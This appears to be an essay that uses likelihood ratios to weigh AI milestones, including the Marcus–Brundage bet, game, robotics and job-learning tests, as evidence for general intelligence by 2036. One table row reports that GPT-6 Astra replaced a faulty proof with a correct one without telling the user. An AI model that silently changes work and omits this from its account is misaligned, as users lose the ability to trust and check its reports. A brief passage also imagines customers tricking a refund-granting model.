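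Forecasters can multiply the ratios of several milestones only if the results are independent. Two independent results with a ratio of 8 each would raise the forecast from 30 to 96 per cent. But a model that can follow the plot of a new novel can probably follow a film script as well, so the second success raises the forecast much less than the first.

A result can also count against narrow tools without favouring general intelligence over gradual broadening. Suppose a forecaster gives general intelligence 30 per cent, gradual broadening 50 per cent and narrow tools 20 per cent. AI then learns to write reliable legal briefs, which had a 90, 80 and 30 per cent chance under the three outcomes. The new probabilities are 37, 55 and 8 per cent. Narrow tools are now unlikely, but the forecaster has learned almost nothing about which of the other two to expect.

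### Chess, Go and the Turing test

People often choose a milestone because a person would need broad intelligence to reach it, but a machine may reach it without broad intelligence. Chess seemed to require reasoning and was easy to score. Deep Blue won by searching through huge numbers of positions and rating them with rules its makers supplied. Go has too many possible moves for that method, so many people thought it would need something closer to human intuition. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. It used neural networks, trained on human games and on games against itself, to select promising moves for a search program to examine. This was arguably a kind of intuition, but AlphaGo could use it only to play Go.

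The Turing test is broader, because a conversation can be about anything, but the result depends on the judges. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a 2023 essay by the software engineer Steve Newman on Second Thoughts, points out that people claimed programs had passed as early as the 1960s, mostly because the judges were unqualified. GPT-4.5 passed in five-minute conversations, which were too short to test whether a model can remember a promise or learn from a mistake.

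Newman describes a cycle in these arguments. Someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, and someone else writes a program that passes it. Once people understand how the program works, they decide the test never required intelligence, and others accuse them of moving the goalposts. We can use likelihood ratios to judge this accusation. If we discover that a narrow method can pass a test, the result was more probable without general intelligence than we had thought, and we should give it less weight. But someone who makes this discovery after every success should suspect that their original forecast was too low.

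Newman wants a good milestone to meet four conditions:

- It has a clear definition and is easy to evaluate.
- Reaching it indicates a real effect on the economy and society.
- It measures the ability people care about, instead of a stand-in that is easier to score.
- Nobody can reach it through a fluke or a trick, which he calls a degenerate solution.

The bar exam does not meet the third condition, because GPT-4 passed it while lacking the memory and reliability that a practising lawyer needs. "The first book by an AI" does not meet the fourth, because a simple program called Racter produced one in 1984, with 120 pages of odd sentences. Publishers and readers were interested only because a computer had written it.

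Newman found it hard to meet his own conditions. He liked the idea of measuring what share of the jobs on a freelance website AI could do. But once AI could do a kind of job, it would take those jobs, leaving only those it couldn't do. The measured share might stay near zero however good AI became. A fixed set of old projects, like the Remote Labor Index, avoids this problem but may no longer represent the work people want done.

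Newman thought only two of his proposed milestones met all four of his conditions: excelling in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, and doing laundry in a stranger's house. The Putnam is a clear test but a poor guide to which side is right about 2036, because it tests checkable mathematics, where both sides expect AI to succeed. Newman meant his conditions for tracking AI's effect on the world. Choosing between the two forecasts requires a fifth, the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely a result is under one forecast than under the other.

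### How Marcus and Brundage's bet works

In 2022 Elon Musk tweeted that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus (2022) questioned that date in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, and drafted a $100,000 bet against it the same day. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) list the five tasks that Marcus chose with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. AI would have to understand films, understand novels, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and convert written proofs into a computer-checkable form. Completing three of the five would count as AGI. The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake and others raised the total to $500,000, but Musk did not take the bet.

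In December 2024, Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI and was optimistic about AI progress, agreed to bet on a longer list of tasks. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage kept four of the five earlier tasks almost word for word. They dropped cooking because they did not want the result to depend on advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. They added six tasks, from playing new video games to making Nobel-level discoveries. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027.

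If Brundage wins, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If Marcus wins, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. In an ordinary bet, Brundage would need about a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even, because 0.91 × $2,000 is about the same as 0.09 × $20,000. But both men have promised to donate their amounts whoever wins, so the result only decides who chooses the charities. The odds are therefore a loose guide to Brundage's confidence, and the two men ask readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

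Judges acceptable to both sides will decide, and they may take months, so the result might not come until 2028. They will ask what was feasible by the end of 2027 with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort on each task, so a task can count even if no company attempted it.

Ten completely separate systems, one for each task, would not count, but Marcus and Brundage allow some tailoring because people also need to see films and practise writing before they can produce a great screenplay. The rule does not clearly exclude three or four specialised systems, though the judges may consider how general the successful systems are.

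### The ten tasks in late 2026

Most of the evidence in the table is indirect, because it comes from work that only resembles the tasks in the bet. Several results are from 2025 and probably understate what newer models can do.

| Task | Well-specified? | Evidence for AI | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the characters and plot | Partly | Many models now handle images and sound | GPT-5 scored 4 out of 10 for vision and 6 for hearing in 2025 |
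| 2. Answer questions about a new novel, including what it only implies | Partly | GPT-5 had full marks for reading and writing in 2025 | GPT-5 scored 4 out of 10 for working memory |
| 3. Write biographies and obituaries as good as those in the *New York Times*, without invented facts | Partly | Mollick found no major factual errors in Fable 5.2's literature website | He found the first version joyless |
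| 4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Mostly | GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer moves than people in ARC-AGI-3's games | Those games are simple, and three models did not improve over 30 trials of a complex board game |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Partly | A program can look up every case that a brief cites | Models tend to give firm answers even when evidence is thin |
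| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by talking to a non-expert | Partly | AI translated a 500,000-line program into another language | The old program showed exactly what the new one should do, which a non-expert can't |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-level books, both fiction and non-fiction | No | Some AI writing gets past publishers | Mowshowitz still called AI "remarkably bad" at writing in November 2026 |
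| 8. Write Oscar-level screenplays | No | Models can write at this length | The weakness in prose probably affects dialogue too |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-level discoveries | No | AI has settled many open problems in mathematics | Alpöge guided the Riemann proof for months, and Marcus knew of no new concept in it |
| 10. Convert published proofs into a form that a program can verify | Yes | About 42 per cent of OpenAI's main October results had Lean versions | Astra replaced a faulty proof with a correct one without telling the user |

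There is little evidence that AI writing gets past publishers. *AI #190*, an October issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, mentions that people in the literary world keep being found to have used AI without disclosing it. If editors print such work without noticing, some of it must be good enough to publish. But people may have rewritten it heavily, and tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement.

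The books, screenplays and discoveries are clearly ill-specified, because experts can disagree for years about which ones deserve a prize. Brundage needs AI to complete eight of the ten tasks, which must include at least one of these three. He therefore can't win the bet on well-specified work alone.

Most of the other tasks have both well-defined and open-ended parts. A judge can check the names of a film's characters against the credits, but there is no answer key for when to laugh. In the coding task, a detailed specification could settle what the program must do, but if the request comes from a non-expert, the task includes finding out what that person wants.

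Marcus and Brundage later made the proof task clearer and easier, after discussions between Davis and the mathematician Daniel Litt. The test will cover 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and their proofs must rely mainly on theorems already in formal libraries. But AI has to convert all 20, so a system that succeeds on 95 per cent of such papers would get a perfect score only 36 per cent of the time.

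### Who is likely to win, and what it would mean

On 2 September 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero", but he did not discuss them individually. His post came just before the release of GPT-6 Astra and a month before OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, which together supply some of the best evidence on games and proofs. His count is defensible on a strict reading, since the tasks specify "almost any" game and "reliably" bug-free code. It looks least secure for converting proofs.

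In the same post, Marcus rejected Musk's newest forecast, which is that AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. All ten tasks are digital, so Brundage will win easily if Musk is right.

The forecasters' odds are old. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed an 83 per cent chance for Marcus and 17 per cent for Brundage, based on 54 forecasters. On a related question, Metaculus users gave a 96 per cent chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030. If that question refers to his 2022 list of five, forecasters were nearly certain that AI would meet Marcus's original standard for AGI but still expected him to win the later bet. Brundage's confidence, recorded in the bet, also dates from December 2024 and should not be taken as his view two years later.

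Marcus still looks more likely to win. The list includes four tasks that ordinary adults could do, two that need an expert and four that push the limits of the most capable people. Even if AI does all of the first six, Brundage needs it to do two of the last four. Converting proofs is the most likely of these, but AI would also have to produce a prize-level book, screenplay or discovery. The first six are not certain either. If AI had a 90 per cent chance at each, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 53 per cent chance of doing all six.

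A win for Marcus would be only weak evidence against general intelligence arriving by 2036. Suppose AI has a 15 per cent chance of doing eight tasks by the end of 2027 if general intelligence arrives by 2036, and a 1 per cent chance if it doesn't. Success would raise the forecast for general intelligence from 30 to 87 per cent, but failure would lower it only to 27 per cent. A generally intelligent system could also fail because, as one reader pointed out under the announcement, hardly anyone can write a Pulitzer-level book.

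Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes on the tasks in their bet would be strong evidence of generality. This is slightly at odds with the objection that Quattrociocchi, Marcus and colleagues raise to judging AGI by success on "fixed or curated task batteries", because the bet is a fixed list and developers will have had three years to prepare for it.

The judges could reduce this problem by recording how much human work each task needed. If the tenth task takes ten person-weeks of adaptation, as the first did, AI is broadening gradually. If it takes only an afternoon of explanation, the system is learning new work much as a capable employee would.

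### Beating any new video game

Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects two simpler milestones in 2027. AI would beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and would control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

Erdil expects both milestones long before 2040, his median date for full automation. In 2025 he told Patel that AI able to do everything a remote worker does might come around 2045. He may have brought his forecast forward by about five years, though the two forecasts don't describe quite the same thing. Lunt, who expects language models to plateau, also predicted that AI would beat a wide variety of unfamiliar games by the end of 2027.

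A result that sceptics and optimists both expect is weak evidence for either view. Suppose the games milestone has a 90 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if general intelligence is coming by 2036, and a 70 per cent chance if it isn't. Success would raise a 30 per cent forecast to about 36 per cent. Failure would lower it to between 12 and 13 per cent, so the milestone is mainly useful because missing it would be evidence against general intelligence by 2036.

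Researchers could test whether a model can beat every game by choosing 50 commercial games of many kinds, all released after the model's training ended. They would give the model only the picture, sound and controls, and compare its progress with that of people new to each game. Beating all 50 would not establish that the model can beat every game, since a model that fails 6 per cent of games would still beat all 50 about one time in 20.

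Astra has already learned simple games that pause until the player moves, but a racing game keeps running while a model computes its next move. A developer could still reach the milestone without building general intelligence, by training a model on thousands of older games and their published walkthroughs. That model might play games very well but be no better at learning office work.

### A robot in an unfamiliar home

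Folding laundry at human speed is easy to time, but the significance of the result depends on the setting. A robot might reach that speed by folding identical towels on a fixed table, or with a person steering it remotely. A stricter test would use a mixed basket from a household the developers had never visited. Researchers would record how long the robot took, how many items the owner refolded, and how often a person helped.

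Newman's test requires much more. The robot enters a house that neither it nor its developers have seen, and the owner briefly explains where things are. It then has to do the laundry, clean up or cook a meal, and succeed consistently in several houses. To do the laundry, it would need to find the detergent, notice a wool jumper and operate an unfamiliar washing machine.

According to Brooks, robots are far from this. In an exchange that Marcus quotes, Brooks said that no deployed humanoid came anywhere near 1 per cent of a person's productivity, and that the figure was rising by less than 0.1 a year. Lunt expects no useful humanoids by the end of 2027, only demonstrations.

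If robots succeeded in unfamiliar homes, that would be strong evidence against Brooks's pessimism but weaker evidence of general intelligence. Kitchens and washing machines are similar from one home to the next, so a company could train its robots in thousands of homes until few surprises were left. Failure would also be weak evidence against general intelligence, because most definitions based on mental ability don't require skilful hands.

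### Months of unsupervised work in a firm

A business could give an AI the range of pans, a budget and the owner's phone number, and leave it alone for six months. Researchers would compare its results with those of human managers in similar businesses and record each time someone had to step in. They would need several businesses because luck strongly affects profits. An AI with only an even chance of making a profit in each of ten businesses would succeed in at least nine about 1 per cent of the time.

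The AI-run shop in San Francisco, one of the few real examples, lost money. Newman suggested a smaller test that many firms could run, in which a language model talks to customers and decides on refunds with no more supervision than an employee gets. In 2023 he thought a model might grant a refund to a customer who claimed to be a wizard and to have cast a spell requiring it. A fair test in 2026 would need customers who try more sophisticated tricks.

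A company could pass a test of whether its AI can run a business by choosing a business with mostly routine decisions, writing fixed rules for the awkward ones, or having staff quietly correct the AI's mistakes. A more informative test would be to change something important halfway through, such as the main supplier, and see whether the AI adjusts without new instructions.

Counting the jobs AI has replaced is a worse measure. Adoption is slow, and Newman notes that some employers will replace staff before the AI is ready and that jobs shift towards the work AI still can't do.

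### Learning a job from experience

A system that learns on the job would not need developers to prepare it separately for each new kind of work, so on-the-job learning is the best single test for distinguishing general intelligence from gradual broadening.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still argued in November 2026 that current models' lack of basic learning abilities limits their productivity, and that it is wrong to assume a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He nevertheless expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 2030, so he does not expect this weakness to last. Three days later, Daniel Kokotajlo argued on Patel's podcast that weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data would disappear fairly quickly once AI had taken over AI research.

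To measure learning, researchers could put one copy of a model in a job for six months, then compare it on the same new tasks with a fresh copy that has read only the staff handbook. They would compare experienced employees with new ones in the same way. If people went from 40 mistakes per 100 tasks to 10 over six months, while the AI went from 40 to 35, the AI would have made one-sixth of the human improvement.

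Any notes the AI wrote should count as part of what it learned, because people keep notes too. But the developer must not switch to a better model halfway through, and its engineers must not study the failures and write new instructions, because then the engineers would have done some of the learning.

The notes that models kept on the board game did not help them play better, which is a discouraging early result. A future model might pass the test in a job so repetitive that it only needs to remember a few hundred cases. Researchers could guard against this by testing the model in several jobs and choosing at least one of them after the model is released.

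### A new concept that experts adopt

An AI that solves an open problem answers a question people already had, while one that introduces a new concept can change which questions they ask. Researchers could measure this influence by counting how many people unconnected to the developer use the concept in their own work within three years, and in how many fields.

By this measure, AI's mathematical results are promising but incomplete. In October 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that AIs are good at "the type of research taste we can measure". Such measurements miss much of what makes a concept valuable, because experts may need years to find out whether it is useful.

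A model could also produce a good concept without having good judgment. If it proposes 10,000 ideas and experts choose the one that works, the experts have done much of the difficult work. Developers should therefore report how many ideas the model proposed and who selected them. Newman would also exclude results that attract attention only because an AI produced them, and results from special-purpose systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He thinks the first few successes might be luck, but would take several in different fields as strong evidence of an important new ability.

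If an AI proposes an important concept in 2034, experts may not have adopted it widely by 2036. A lack of wide adoption by then would therefore be weak evidence against general intelligence, especially in fields where experiments take years.

### Signs that progress is staying with checkable tasks

Missing these milestones would support the strong thesis only if AI keeps improving at checkable work. If progress in mathematics and programming stops too, a shortage of money, chips or electricity would explain the failure just as well. A long deliberate pause in AI development would also make the comparison unreliable, so forecasters should postpone each deadline by at least the length of the pause.

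The absence of the same result becomes stronger evidence as time passes. The table illustrates this with guesses about on-the-job learning, again starting from a 30 per cent forecast of general intelligence by 2036.

| Still no on-the-job learning at the end of | Chance of this if general intelligence arrives by 2036 | Chance of this if it doesn't | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 80% | 95% | 27% |
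| 2030 | 50% | 90% | 19% |
| 2033 | 20% | 85% | 9% |

If this ability were still missing in 2028, that would be only weak evidence against general intelligence by 2036, because many people who expect general intelligence by then would not expect the ability so soon. Its absence in 2033 would be strong evidence against their view. On the same figures, its arrival by the end of 2030 would raise the forecast probability of general intelligence by 2036 to 68 per cent.

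Video games provide an earlier test. Even Lunt expected AI to beat most new games by the end of 2027. If it still can't by the end of 2028, that should noticeably lower forecasts of general intelligence, particularly if AI has continued to solve open problems in mathematics.

Human-graded work gives a more direct comparison. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 15.8 per cent in July 2026. If the odds of success on a project doubled every year from then, much more slowly than they had risen over the previous nine months, the score would reach about two-thirds by the end of 2029. A score below 30 per cent at that point would be a clear stall. For a fair comparison, the graders would have to keep the same standards, and the agents would need at least as much money and as good a harness as before. Even a high score would not entirely rule out the strong thesis, because these projects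 come with clear briefs.

Writing will take longer to provide useful evidence. Lunt predicted that at the end of 2027 AI would still be unable to tell new funny jokes, write clever prose, or come up with great business ideas and products that people want. If he is right, that will be only slight evidence of a lasting limit, because the date is so close. If AI still had these weaknesses at the end of 2031, that would be much stronger evidence against general intelligence by 2036. Lunt also expects more public discussion of "AI code rot" by the end of 2027, but complaints can grow simply because more people use AI to program.

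The most informative failure would come after AI had taken over AI research, because that is when Kokotajlo expects the remaining weaknesses to disappear. Suppose a company hands nearly all its research to AI in 2028, and over the next two years its models improve rapidly at mathematics and programming but hardly at all at managing a business or learning a job. If the chance of this result is 20 per cent when general intelligence is coming by 2036 and 70 per cent when it isn't, the result would lower a 30 per cent forecast of general intelligence by 2036 to 11 per cent.
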